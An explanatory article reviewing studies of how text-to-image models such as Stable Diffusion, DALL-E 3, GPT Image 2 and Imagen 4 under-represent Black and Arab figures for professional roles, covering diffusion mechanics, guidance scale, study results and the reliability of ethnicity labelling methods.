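# Under-representation of Black and Arab figures in text-to-image outputs for professional and technical roles

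## What the finding says and how text-to-image models work

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description. People use these models for advertisements, teaching material and web pages, and many of the pictures they request show somebody at work. They usually name the job without describing what the worker looks like.

In *How Do Generative Models Draw a Software Engineer?*, Fadahunsi, d'Aloisio and colleagues (2025) gave three versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, the prompt "Photo portrait of a software engineer that fixes bugs" twenty times each. For both Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL, nineteen of the twenty pictures fell into a single ethnic group. The published score does not show which group, but both versions drew mostly White figures throughout the study, so it was almost certainly White. If so, at most one picture in each set of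 twenty could have shown a Black or Arab person.

Studies generally find that text-to-image models rarely or never draw Black people when a prompt asks for a professional or technical worker and names no ethnicity. The same appears to be true for Arab people, but there is much less evidence because many studies have no category for them.

A group is under-represented when its share of the pictures is smaller than its share in a stated reference distribution, such as equal shares for every group or the make-up of a real workforce.

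The finding is a complaint about frequency, meaning how often a group appears in response to a given request. Critics often conflate it with complaints about placement and caricature. Placement concerns which requests produce pictures of the group. A model could include Black people in a fair share of all its pictures of workers and still show nearly all of them as cleaners and none as surgeons. Caricature concerns how the person looks, as when every Arab doctor wears a white robe and stands in front of a desert.

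Complaints about frequency, placement and caricature require different evidence and different remedies. Counting figures for one job can establish a problem of frequency. Establishing a problem of placement requires comparing counts across many jobs, and counting cannot detect caricature. A remedy for one problem can also make another worse. For example, adding the word "Arab" to a prompt may well produce more Arab figures, but they may all be wearing the same robe.

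### From noise to picture

The most common kind of text-to-image model is the diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps guided by the text. Aboulalaâ (2026) explains this process plainly in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* and names Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2, Imagen and Midjourney as systems that use it.

Training starts from pairs, each consisting of a picture and its caption. Stable Diffusion 2, for instance, learned from a filtered version of LAION-5B, a very large collection of images with captions, and the captions were in English. The training software takes a picture $x_0$, picks a noise level $t$ at random, and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

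$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

The quantity $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from almost 1, where the picture is nearly clean, to almost 0, where only static remains. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise. The software compares this estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference. It repeats this with other pictures an enormous number of times.

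Nothing in that objective refers to jobs or ethnicity. The network learns to link words with appearances only because the links reduce its error. They help most at high noise levels, where the picture gives almost no information and the caption is the best clue. The estimate with the smallest squared error is then an average over the training pictures that fit the caption. If most pictures with "software engineer" in the caption show light-skinned men, that average is weighted towards light-skinned men.

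A text encoder, a separate network such as CLIP or T5, converts the caption into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design that Stable Diffusion follows. In this design, the vectors enter the image network through cross-attention layers, which weigh each part of the emerging picture against each part of the text. A colour picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels consists of about 3.1 million numbers, so to save computing power, Rombach and colleagues first compress the pictures, run the noising and denoising on the compressed version, and expand the result at the end.

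To make a new picture, the software encodes the prompt and starts from pure static. A number called the random seed determines the static. The network uses the prompt to estimate the noise in the image, the software removes a little of the estimated noise, and the cycle repeats. Stable Diffusion 3 goes through 50 of these denoising steps by default, according to *SustainDiffusion* (d'Aloisio, Fadahunsi and colleagues, 2025). The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the process as refining coarse structure into fine detail, so the rough shape of a head and shoulders emerges well before the eyelashes.

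One more setting matters a good deal here. With the procedure as described so far, pictures tend to match their prompts only loosely. Most systems therefore run the network twice at every step, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerate the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(\varnothing) + w\,\big(\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big)$$

The multiplier $w$ is the guidance scale. At 0 the prompt has no effect, at 1 the formula gives the ordinary estimate for that prompt, and larger values push the picture harder towards the prompt. D'Aloisio and colleagues give 7.0 as the default for Stable Diffusion 3. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) proposed the method as a way to trade the diversity of the pictures against their quality.

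The lost diversity can include diversity of people. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, note that a higher guidance scale can alter the demographic make-up of the output, and explain why with an idealised formula. Under guidance, the probability of a picture $x$ is roughly proportional to $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^w$, where $p(x)$ is how common such a picture is in general and $p(c \mid x)$ is how well the text fits it.

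Suppose that two groups are equally common in a model's pictures of people, and that the words "software engineer" fit pictures of the first group twice as well as pictures of the second. At a guidance scale of 1, the model produces pictures of the two groups in a ratio of 2 to 1. The ratio rises to 8 to 1 at a scale of 3 and 128 to 1 at a scale of 7, where the second group appears in less than one picture in a hundred. Real models do not follow this arithmetic exactly, since the formula holds only approximately and at a single step. But it makes it plausible that a mild association in the training data could leave a group almost absent from the outputs without anyone intending it.

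### Why bias belongs to many pictures

The same prompt with a new random seed gives a different picture, usually of a different person. A prompt therefore defines a probability distribution over pictures, and each picture is one draw from it. This is true of any text-to-image system that uses randomness, including commercial ones whose developers do not publish how they work.

A single picture of a White software engineer is not evidence of bias, because many software engineers are White. Any bias would be in the proportions across many pictures, so Rahman and colleagues define it as the distance between a reference value and the average of some feature of the pictures over many random starts, with the prompt and guidance scale fixed. A user who asks for one picture and gets a plausible engineer cannot detect such a bias.

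Twenty pictures are a better sample than one, but still a small one. If a model drew Black engineers in one picture out of ten, about 12% of batches of twenty would contain none (0.9 multiplied by itself twenty times). At one picture in twenty, the figure is 36%. Rahman and colleagues also give a deliberately cautious formula for the margin of error. For one prompt at one guidance scale, the margin at 95% confidence is about 30 percentage points with twenty pictures and about 7 points with 400. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 400 pictures per prompt from each model because small batches can easily misrepresent what a model usually does. The finding therefore rests on the same pattern recurring over dozens of other tasks, and the twenty pictures of bug-fixing engineers are an illustration of it.

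### What a neutral prompt leaves open

A neutral prompt names a role or a task but no ethnicity, skin tone or gender. (Balestri uses the term more narrowly, for prompts such as "a person" that omit the profession too.) The sentence "a software engineer fixes a bug" doesn't mention skin colour, but a photograph of the engineer's face has to show it. An image can avoid showing a face by using a silhouette or a pair of hands on a keyboard, but Fadahunsi and colleagues ruled this out by opening each prompt with "photo portrait". The model then has to fill in the unspecified appearance using only what it learned in training and the random seed.

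The default figure is the kind of person a model draws when the prompt does not specify who the person is. A default can be weak, with one type of person only the most common among several, or so strong that other types hardly appear. It can also change with the job, so one model may have different defaults for "nurse" and "engineer".

Such defaults could come from what linguists call markedness, which Balestri discusses. Speakers tend to mention what departs from an assumed norm and leave the norm unmentioned. A caption writer with this habit will write "a Black engineer" under one photograph but just "an engineer" under a photograph of a White engineer. A model trained on such captions would associate the word "engineer" with White faces more strongly than the photographs alone would justify. How much of the gap this explains is an empirical question.

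A request for "a Black software engineer" tests whether a model can draw such a person, while a neutral request for "a software engineer" tests how often it does so unasked. A model can therefore do well on explicit requests and poorly on neutral ones, which most users will type because they have no particular person in mind.

In many newer systems, a language model also rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches the image model, usually to add visual detail. This revision can determine characteristics of the person shown before any denoising starts. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) reproduces a rewritten prompt about a cab driver that contains the phrase "He wears a worn leather jacket". The driver's gender in this example comes from the language model, and the image model follows the rewritten prompt. In such systems, both models shape the default figure.

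### "Black" and "Arab" as labels for people who do not exist

*Stable Bias*, by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, notes that the figures in generated images have "no inherent gender or ethnicity", but they have features that viewers interpret as social markers. Studies can therefore record only apparent ethnicity, meaning the label that an observer or a classifier gives to a figure. "The model drew no Black engineers" is shorthand for saying that the person or program doing the labelling labelled none of the figures Black, and such labels are sometimes wrong.

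The label "Black" depends mainly on features visible in a portrait. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) describes race as a social construct based on physical characteristics such as skin colour, hair texture and facial features. The category's boundaries are not sharp. Lighting changes apparent skin tone, and a dark-skinned person from southern India would not usually count as Black. Still, two viewers of the same portrait will often agree on whether the label applies.

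Naik and Nushi distinguish race from ethnicity, which covers a person's cultural background, including language, traditions and history. "Arab" is an ethnicity by this definition, because Arabs chiefly share the Arabic language and its culture, and neither is visible in a face. Some Lebanese Arabs are as pale as northern Europeans, while many Sudanese Arabs are dark-skinned and could reasonably be called both Arab and Black, which a scheme with one label per figure cannot record. Many Iranians and Turks are not Arabs but could pass for Arabs in a photograph.

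Researchers mostly get around this by using region instead of language. Naik and Nushi sort figures into seven groups, which include "Middle East" but not "Arab". Fadahunsi and colleagues have an "Arab" category, but it also includes Middle Eastern figures. Region is a rough substitute because the Middle East includes tens of millions of people who are not Arabs and excludes Morocco and Algeria, which have large Arab populations.

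A labeller who has to find Arabs in a set of portraits is likely to fall back on cues such as a headscarf, a robe, a beard or a desert background. An Arab engineer in a T-shirt at an office desk may then be labelled White or Hispanic. A count of zero Arab figures is therefore more ambiguous than a count of zero Black ones. The model may have drawn nobody whom a viewer would take for an Arab, or it may have drawn a few whom the labeller put in another category. Reliance on these cues also means that a model could raise its count of Arab engineers by drawing more of them in headdresses, which would make the stereotyping worse.

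## How Stable Diffusion draws software engineers

The twenty bug-fixing engineers come from a much larger experiment. Fadahunsi and colleagues compared three versions of Stable Diffusion at their default settings: SD 2 from 2022, SD XL from 2023 and SD 3 from 2024. They chose this family because it was widely used. According to one industry survey, systems built on it produced about 80% of AI-generated images in 2023.

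The prompts described 56 tasks from software work. Some involve code, such as fixing bugs or reviewing pull requests (changes a colleague proposes to the code). Others could be part of almost any office job, such as writing emails or having meetings. Each task appeared in two prompt styles, for example "Photo portrait of a person that writes emails" and "Photo portrait of a software engineer that writes emails". Each of the three Stable Diffusion versions produced twenty pictures per prompt, or 1,120 per style, for a total of 6,720.

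BLIP, a program that answers questions about images, then named each figure's ethnicity. Its answers matched the researchers' own labels in 91% to 100% of the pictures they checked, depending on the batch. The researchers sorted the answers into Arab, Asian, Black, White and Other, using the 2021 census of England and Wales as a guide, and nothing ended up in Other. The groups are broad, with Indian figures counted as Asian and Hispanic figures as White.

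Fadahunsi and colleagues chose equal shares as their reference distribution, with 25% for each of the four groups that appeared. They accept that real software teams may not look like this, but argue that image models should counteract existing imbalances instead of reinforcing them.

### How skewed the pictures were

The study measures ethnicity bias with a max-min score, which is the share of the most frequent group minus the share of the least frequent one. A score of 0 means equal shares, and a score of 1 means every picture shows the same group. The gender score is likewise the difference between the shares of men and women.

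The separate shares of Black and Arab figures appear only in a bar chart, without numbers, but the scores limit how large they can be, because the largest group's share is at least as large as the score. SD 2 scored 0.86 with the job title, so one group filled at least 86% of the pictures and the other three had at most 14% between them. If Black and Arab figures were the two rarest groups, as the researchers' description suggests, together they had at most two-thirds of that remainder, or about 9% of the pictures, compared with 50% under equal shares.

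| Model | Prompt style | Gender score | Ethnicity score | Ceiling for Black and Arab figures together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 2 | "a person" | 0.47 | 0.63 | 25% |
| SD 2 | "a software engineer" | 0.98 | 0.86 | 9% |
| SD XL | "a person" | 0.71 | 0.84 | 11% |
| SD XL | "a software engineer" | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1–2% |
| SD 3 | "a person" | 0.59 | 0.56 | 29% |
| SD 3 | "a software engineer" | 1.00 | 0.69 | 21% |

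These are upper limits, and the true shares may be much lower. The range for SD XL reflects a small discrepancy in the published results. White people were the largest group among the software engineers it drew, and everyone else made up about 1% of the pictures according to the overall score, or about 3% according to the scores for individual tasks.

Fadahunsi and colleagues write that all three models "significantly" under-represent Black and Arab figures, but they appear to report no significance test for those shares. A test would add little for the two groups combined, because the highest ceiling in the table is 21 percentage points below an equal share. With 1,120 pictures, chance would typically move a share by no more than about 3 points either way. Pictures made from the same prompt resemble one another, which widens the margin, but only to about 13 points even if each set of twenty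 counted as a single picture.

The evidence is weaker for each group separately. With SD 3 and "a person", the scores alone are consistent with one of the two groups reaching 22%, close to an equal share, if the other was almost absent. The claim that both groups fell well short in every condition therefore depends on the bar chart and the researchers' reading of it.

### What the job title changes

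Adding the job title sharply increased the share of men. When the prompt asked for "a person that performs support tasks", the gender scores were 0.10 for SD 3 and 0.20 for both SD 2 and SD XL, so men and women were almost equally common. When "software engineer" replaced "person", the scores rose to 1.00, 1.00 and 0.90, and nearly all the figures were men. The effect was similar across tasks, and with the job title SD 3 scored 1.00 on 54 of the 56.

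Unlike gender, ethnicity was already badly skewed when the prompt left out the job title, so the words "software engineer" cannot have caused that skew. In pictures of people performing support tasks, SD 2 and SD XL produced nearly equal numbers of men and women, but all twenty people belonged to one ethnic group.

Four tasks show roughly how much the ethnicity scores varied. In each cell, the first number is for "a person" and the second is for "a software engineer".

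| Task | SD 2 | SD XL | SD 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performs support tasks | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.90 | 0.75 → 0.75 |
| Restructures code | 0.30 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 1.00 | 0.50 → 0.65 |
| Helps others | 0.45 → 0.75 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.60 → 1.00 |
| Assesses potential problems | 0.85 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.65 → 0.40 |

SD 2 scored 0.30 for "a person that restructures code", the lowest ethnicity score in the study. A score that low requires all four groups to appear among the twenty pictures, so SD 2 could draw Black and Arab people at a keyboard without a specific request for them. When the prompt used the job title, eighteen of the twenty pictures showed the same group. That left two pictures for the other three groups, so at least one group was missing.

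When the prompt included the job title, the number of tasks (out of 56) on which all twenty pictures showed a single group rose from 22 to 39 for SD XL, from 5 to 12 for SD 2, and only from 2 to 3 for SD 3. For SD 3, the job title raised the scores for 29 tasks, lowered them for 23 and left 4 unchanged.

Adding the job title made the pictures less diverse, but in SD 3 it did so mainly by making the tasks resemble one another. SD 3's overall ethnicity score rose from 0.56 to 0.69, while the average of its 56 task scores hardly changed, going from 0.69 to 0.73. An overall score well below the task average usually means that different groups dominated different tasks and partly cancelled out in the total. Without the job title, SD 3 seems to have drawn mostly White people for some tasks and mostly Asian people for others. With it, the same group dominated much more consistently. SD 2 shows a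 similar pattern, with an average task score of 0.79 against an overall score of 0.63 for "a person", and 0.88 against 0.86 for "a software engineer".

With twenty pictures, a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between two scores could easily be chance, so any single row is weak evidence. Fadahunsi and colleagues found no pattern in the tasks with high ethnicity scores in SD 3, which included committing code, helping others and writing documentation. Much of that variation may be noise. The drop from four groups to at most three for restructuring code is harder to attribute to chance because the score tripled, but it is also the most extreme of many cases.

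### From White figures to Asian ones

SD 2 and SD XL drew mostly White figures in both prompt styles. SD 3 drew far more Asian figures, and when the prompt mentioned a software engineer, Asian figures outnumbered White ones. The researchers call this a slight bias, but "slight" seems too weak for a score of 0.69, which means the largest group must have filled at least 69% of the pictures. If that group was Asian, fewer than a third of SD 3's software engineers were White. The study used a single category for all Asian figures, so it doesn't show whether they looked Indian, Chinese or something else.

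Fadahunsi and colleagues suggest that the change comes from SD 3's training data, which they describe as more heterogeneous. SD 2 was trained on web images with English captions, and its documentation warns of a bias towards White and Western figures. SD XL was trained on a private collection that its developers have not described in detail. SD 3 was trained on a billion synthetic and publicly available images, then on 30 million pictures selected for visual quality and 3 million items of data showing which outputs people prefer.

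That explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. A test would require training the same model on different datasets and comparing the results. SD 3 also differs from earlier versions in its network design, so the data is only one of several things that changed.

Even if the data is responsible, a more varied set of pictures of programmers would not necessarily contain many more Black or Arab faces. It would probably contain many more Asian ones, because India and China have enormous software industries. This is a guess, since outsiders cannot inspect the dataset, but it fits the results.

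The max-min score can also improve without any gain for the rarest groups. A hypothetical model whose pictures are 86% White, 10% Asian, 2% Black and 2% Arab would score 0.84. If a new version drew 71% Asian, 25% White, 2% Black and 2% Arab figures, the score would fall to 0.69. The new version would look less biased, but Black and Arab people would appear just as rarely. Something like this seems to have happened between SD 2 and SD 3, although the real shares were different.

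SD 3's developers also filtered its training data and ran safety checks, partly to reduce bias. Fadahunsi and colleagues conclude that these measures failed for software engineers. This is not very surprising, because removing offensive pictures from a collection doesn't add any missing pictures of Black or Arab engineers.

### How far "regardless of the prompt style" goes

According to the study's abstract, all the models under-represent Black and Arab figures "regardless of the prompt style used". This claim rests on two templates that differ only in "a person" and "a software engineer". Both are in English, begin with "Photo portrait of" and ask for one individual, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap would shrink with "an illustration of", a prompt in Arabic or a request for a whole team.

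The "person" style is also a weak control because many of its prompts describe tasks, such as reviewing pull requests, that strongly suggest a software engineer. Tasks that don't suggest the profession are more informative. For "a person that writes emails", the ethnicity scores were 0.95 for SD 2, 1.00 for SD XL and 0.85 for SD 3. This suggests that much of the skew comes from how these models draw people in general, and that the profession adds to it. The study has no prompts unrelated to office work, which would be needed to test this directly.

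Each version also ran at its own default settings, so the differences between versions may come partly from settings such as the guidance scale. The defaults are the right settings for testing what people get when they download a model and type a prompt, but they are less useful for working out why SD 3 behaves differently from SD 2.

The same four researchers have since published a longer version in *Information and Software Technology*. Its title widens the subject from Stable Diffusion to "open-source image generation models", but the numbers here all come from the original version of January 2025. D'Aloisio and colleagues, an overlapping team, also used the 56 tasks to test a method that cut SD 3's ethnicity bias by 59%.

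### Other models and other wordings

The task list and the idea of running it with and without a job title came from an earlier experiment on DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. OpenAI had announced a technique meant to make the people in DALL-E 2's images reflect the diversity of the world's population. In *A case study of fairness in generated images of Large Language Models*, Sami, Sami and Barclay (2023) tested whether it worked for software tasks by generating 2,280 images, again with twenty per prompt.

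When Sami and colleagues began the prompt with "As a software engineer", only 2% of the images had a woman as the main figure, and 45 of the 56 tasks produced no women. Without that phrase, women outnumbered men on just two tasks, commenting on project milestones and providing enhancements. The job title therefore also affects gender in a different company's model and with a differently worded template. Sami and colleagues report nothing on ethnicity, however, so their experiment provides no support for the findings on Black and Arab figures.

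Evidence on ethnicity in commercial products comes from a smaller study, *What Does a Software Engineer Look Like?* (Bano, Gunatilake and Hoda, 2025), which simulated hiring with GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. Both relied on the image model DALL-E 3. Each system wrote profiles of imaginary candidates, picked the best five for each of four software jobs and drew them. The researchers repeated the exercise with versions of the profiles that gave no names or gendered pronouns. Two of the researchers labelled the resulting 80 images by hand and discussed disagreements with the third.

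The researchers saw no Black or Middle Eastern people in GPT-4's images of candidates whose profiles indicated gender, even though GPT-4 had shortlisted such candidates. Its top choice for the junior position was a Muslim woman from the Middle East. They also remarked that the non-Caucasian candidates often had "whitewashed" features. In the set without names or gendered pronouns, GPT-4 drew only men. Most were Caucasian, and African and Middle Eastern figures were among the less frequent groups.

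Copilot did somewhat better with the same image model, DALL-E 3. African and Middle Eastern figures remained under-represented when the profiles indicated gender. When gender was removed, the researchers saw Caucasian, Asian, African and Hispanic or Latino figures, but did not list Middle Eastern ones. The contrast between the two products suggests that the other parts of a product, including the language model that passes the request to the image model, can change who appears.

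This study is weaker evidence than its striking details suggest. Each combination of product and profile type had only about twenty images, and Bano and colleagues mostly describe the ethnic make-up in words such as "less frequently" instead of giving counts. The prompts were also not neutral, because the images depicted particular candidates, many of whom lived in particular cities or had names that hinted at their ethnicity. The Middle Eastern candidate's profile gave the system reason to draw someone who looked Middle Eastern, but apparently it didn't. However, she is only one candidate, and her portrait may show a woman whose appearance the labellers didn't associate with the region.

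### One engineer or a whole team

These experiments all predate the image models in use today. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) tested two recent models, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4. They based 25 prompts on topics from real university courses, such as "create a picture of a software engineer debugging a project", and generated ten images per prompt with each model. Two people then labelled the skin tone in each of the 500 images as light, medium or dark.

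Pictures of one person were still heavily skewed toward light skin. The published counts add up to 113 of 134 lone figures with light skin for GPT Image 2 (84%) and 109 of 115 for Imagen 4 (95%). The skew was clearest in pictures of debugging, where all 20 of GPT Image 2's lone figures and 19 of Imagen 4's 20 had light skin. GPT Image 2 was more varied on a few subjects. Half of its lone figures in pictures about user interfaces or the use of AI did not have light skin.

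Pictures of several people were more mixed. Entezami and colleagues conclude that both models strongly tend to give groups a range of skin tones, but their counts support this only for GPT Image 2, where about 91% of the figures belonged to groups with more than one skin tone. For Imagen 4, the share was about 44%, and most of those figures came from pictures of people programming together.

Some of the difference between lone figures and groups comes from the number of people. A group counts as diverse if it contains at least two skin tones, and a picture of five people has five chances to include somebody who isn't light-skinned. If GPT Image 2 drew each member of a group independently, with the same 84% chance of light skin as a lone figure, around 58% of its five-person groups would still be mixed. The actual share is well above that, so the model probably does treat groups differently.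 However, the prompts also differed in subject. Prompts about debugging tended to produce one person and prompts about agile teams several, and nobody ran the same prompt while changing only the number of people.

Every prompt in the Stable Diffusion experiment asked for a portrait of one person. If older models behave like the newer ones, Fadahunsi and colleagues tested the kind of request that produces the greatest skew, and their scores may overstate the problem for pictures of teams. But people very often ask for a picture of a single engineer at a desk, and two much newer models still draw that engineer with light skin most of the time, even when the prompt is worded quite differently from "Photo portrait of".

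Skin tone only partly indicates whether a figure is Black, and it is a poor indicator of whether a figure is Arab. Because 95% of the engineers Imagen 4 shows alone have light skin, very few of them can be Black, which fits the earlier evidence that Black figures are under-represented. But an Arab engineer could fall into any of the three skin-tone categories, so the light-skinned majority might include a number of Arabs or none.

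## Deciding the apparent ethnicity of a generated person

Every count of Black or Arab figures depends on who or what does the labelling. Researchers mostly use vision-language models, face classifiers, skin-tone scales or human annotators. People and programs usually recognise Black figures fairly reliably but are worse at recognising Arab figures, which some labelling schemes have no way to record.

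### Questions to a vision-language model

Fadahunsi and colleagues used BLIP to label the ethnicity of the generated software engineers. BLIP is a small vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and answers in words. They asked it, "What is the ethnicity of the person in this image?" They gave it no list to choose from, and its answers apparently ranged from "Caucasian" and "African American" to "German" and "Italian".

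An open question allows BLIP to answer "Arab" even if that option was never listed. But if BLIP rarely gives that answer, it is hard to tell whether the image model draws few Arabs or BLIP seldom uses the word. It is also unclear which version of BLIP produced the labels. The study names one designed to write captions, not to answer questions, though this may just be an error in the write-up.

Other researchers give the model a fixed list of racial groups to choose from. In *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the correct group out of seven for 68% of faces, while FairFace, a specialised classifier, did so for 72%. Newer models may well do better.

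Which wrong label a model assigns matters as much as how often it is wrong. According to *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026), an experimental model, LaViDa-Dream, labelled 44% of Middle Eastern faces East Asian. LaViDa-LLaDA, a sister model with the same training pipeline, tended to default to Indian and White instead. Two audits of the same pictures, each using a different one of these models, could therefore miscount Arab figures as members of different groups.

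### Face classifiers

A face classifier takes a cropped face and returns a probability for each group on a fixed list. Cropping removes most of the clothing and background, so a robe or a desert should affect the label less than it would with BLIP, although a headscarf usually stays in the frame.

Many audits use FairFace. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built it from 108,501 photographs, most of them from Flickr, roughly balanced across seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Three crowd workers judged each face, and the researchers kept a label if at least two workers agreed on it. If all three gave different answers, three more people judged the face, and the researchers discarded the photograph if those three also disagreed. FairFace was therefore trained on faces that strangers could agree on, and its answer counts as "correct" when it matches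 the crowd's impression.

Kärkkäinen and Joo then tested the classifier on photographs from three other sources. The table gives the share of faces in each group that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Source of photographs | Black | Middle Eastern |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 69.5% | 74.3% |
| News media | 89.0% | 70.4% |
| Protest images | 85.9% | 77.9% |
| Average | 81.5% | 74.2% |

On average, FairFace missed about one in four Middle Eastern faces and fewer than one in five Black ones, though on the Twitter photographs it did better with Middle Eastern faces.

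*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested three labelling programs on 1,832 generated faces rather than photographs of real people. The researchers asked two image models for groups of people with the same ethnicity and gender, such as "a group of three Black women", and treated the prompt as the correct label. FairFace labelled 95.7% of the faces correctly. CLIP, which can label a picture by matching it to short descriptions, scored 95.3%, and DeepFace scored 87.7%.

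These scores cover only White, Black, Asian and Indian faces, because the researchers dropped the Middle Eastern category, citing earlier reports that classifiers confuse it with others. The test was probably also easier than a real audit, because an image model prompted to draw Black women is likely to produce faces that are easy to recognise as Black, while a neutral prompt may produce more ambiguous ones.

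DeepFace, a free software package, sorts faces into six groups: Asian, White, Middle Eastern, Indian, Latino and Black. Its developer trained the race model on FairFace's photographs and reports an overall accuracy of 68%, which does not show how well the model recognises Black or Middle Eastern faces. *Race and Ethnicity Prediction in Keras* (2019) reports that adding a second dataset raised the accuracy to 72%. The developer kept the less accurate model because the second dataset put Middle Eastern and Latino people under "Others", so combining the datasets would have removed both categories.

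### Skin-tone scales

A skin-tone scale places skin colour on a range from light to dark. The Fitzpatrick scale has six types, which dermatologists originally used to describe how skin reacts to the sun. The newer Monk scale has ten tones and covers dark skin better.

Balestri used software to place faces from two commercial models, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, on several of these scales. The software first corrects the picture's colours, using the brightest parts of the background as a reference for white. It then masks out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, finds the dominant colours in the remaining skin, and picks the closest tone on each scale.

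This procedure is repeatable and needs no racial categories, but lighting can change a face's rating by more than one step on the Monk scale. Blush can also make the software rate skin as darker, and Balestri noticed that the models often drew women with blush on their cheeks.

Skin tone is a poor guide to ethnicity. Kärkkäinen and Joo measured skin colour in their own dataset and found that it could not separate East Asian faces from White ones. A skin-tone scale can therefore give a rough upper limit on the number of Black figures, but it is almost useless for counting Arab ones.

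A skin-tone scale is more useful alongside another labeller. When Balestri ran DeepFace on the same pictures, it labelled about 96% of the figures from both models White. For the prompt "a person", Gemini's figures were on average more than 1.6 steps darker on the Monk scale than GPT's. The racial labels alone would not have shown this difference. Make-up may explain part of it, because Gemini drew mostly women.

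### Human annotators

Human annotators see the whole image and usually choose the person's apparent ethnicity from a list. They are slow and expensive, so studies with thousands of images often use them only to check a classification program's labels on a small sample.

Researchers commonly measure agreement between annotators with a score called kappa, which is 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) had at least two of their four annotators label each of about 500 pictures. Kappa was 0.82 for gender and 0.74 for race, which is good but leaves a fair number of disputed figures. Annotators who share an assumption can also agree and both be wrong, so a high kappa does not guarantee that the labels are accurate.

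The most informative test of human labellers comes from Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*. Nineteen people each saw 300 generated faces, 50 for each of six groups, and gave their first impression of each face's ethnicity. An answer was correct if it matched the group named in the prompt. The labellers correctly identified 97% of Black faces, 96% of Asian faces and 89% of White faces. They labelled Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern, so they must have identified fewer than half of those faces correctly.

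This result isn't directly comparable with FairFace's 74% on real photographs, because the two tests measure different things. In FairFace's test, an answer was correct if it matched the impression that crowd workers shared. In the test with generated faces, an image model may have drawn someone who looked Indian when prompted for "Middle Eastern", in which case the viewers were not at fault. Wei and colleagues noticed a similar problem in some models, whose "Indian" faces closely resembled Latino ones.

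Wei and colleagues also examined how FairFace's network represents the generated faces. For each pair of groups, they divided the distance between the groups' centres by the typical spread within them. The result was about 6 to 7 for any two of the White, Black and Asian groups, but below 0.5 for any two of the Middle Eastern, Indian and Latino groups, which therefore overlap almost completely. They conclude that nobody can reliably tell these three groups apart from a picture alone. That may be true of these pictures, but the measurement comes from FairFace's own network, so it cannot rule out a weakness in FairFace. The panel of nineteen volunteers was also small, and its members were recruited through personal contacts.

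### Groups that disappear into other categories

The results depend on how researchers group the labels. In the broad groups that Fadahunsi and colleagues used, an Arab engineer would count as Asian if BLIP made the same mistake as the human viewers and answered "Indian", and as White if it answered "Hispanic". Some of the many SD 3 figures counted as Asian could therefore look Arab to other viewers, although the study does not show how many.

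Other schemes have no category for Arab figures. According to *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (2025), FairFace offers two sets of labels, one with the full seven groups and one with only White, Black, Asian and Indian. An audit that uses the shorter set has to put every Arab figure into one of those four groups, so it will count no Arabs even if the image model generates them.

Wei and colleagues combined Middle Eastern, Indian and Latino faces into a group called "Others", and they acknowledge that their audit cannot detect under-representation within it. A model could generate many Indian faces and no Arab ones, and the share of "Others" might still look normal.

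Raza and colleagues' annotators labelled a few figures Middle Eastern or Latino, but the published shares cover only Asian, Black and White figures and add up to 100% without the others. For nurses that the open model FLUX.1 drew from a prompt asking for diversity, the shares are 17% Asian and 83% White. The batch had ten pictures, and those percentages are only possible with ten or fewer if one out of six was labelled Asian and five White. The calculation therefore leaves out four pictures, some of which may have shown Middle Eastern nurses.

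There are good reasons for these choices, since very small groups produce noisy percentages and a separate count based on unreliable labels could mislead people more than no count. But as a result, much of the literature cannot show whether image models under-represent Arabs, and readers can easily mistake the missing category for the absence of a problem.

### Why high accuracy can hide a missed group

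Fadahunsi and colleagues included an Arab category. They checked BLIP on 89 pictures for each combination of model and prompt style and found accuracies of 0.91 to 1.00, but a labeller can reach such scores without recognising any Arab figures.

Suppose 87 of the 89 pictures show White figures and two show Arab ones, and the labeller marks all 89 as White. Its accuracy is then 87/89, or 0.98.

Fadahunsi and colleagues also report a weighted F1 score, because accuracy can mislead when groups differ in size. The F1 score for a group combines precision (how many of the figures given that label belong to the group) with recall (how many members of the group receive the label):

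$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For White figures, precision is 87/89 and recall is 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.989. For Arab figures, recall is 0, so the F1 score is 0. The weighted score then averages the two in proportion to the size of each group:

$$\frac{87 \times 0.989 + 2 \times 0}{89} \approx 0.97$$

The weighting gives the two Arab figures almost no influence, so the score stays high. A simple average of the two F1 scores would be 0.49, which would make the failure obvious.

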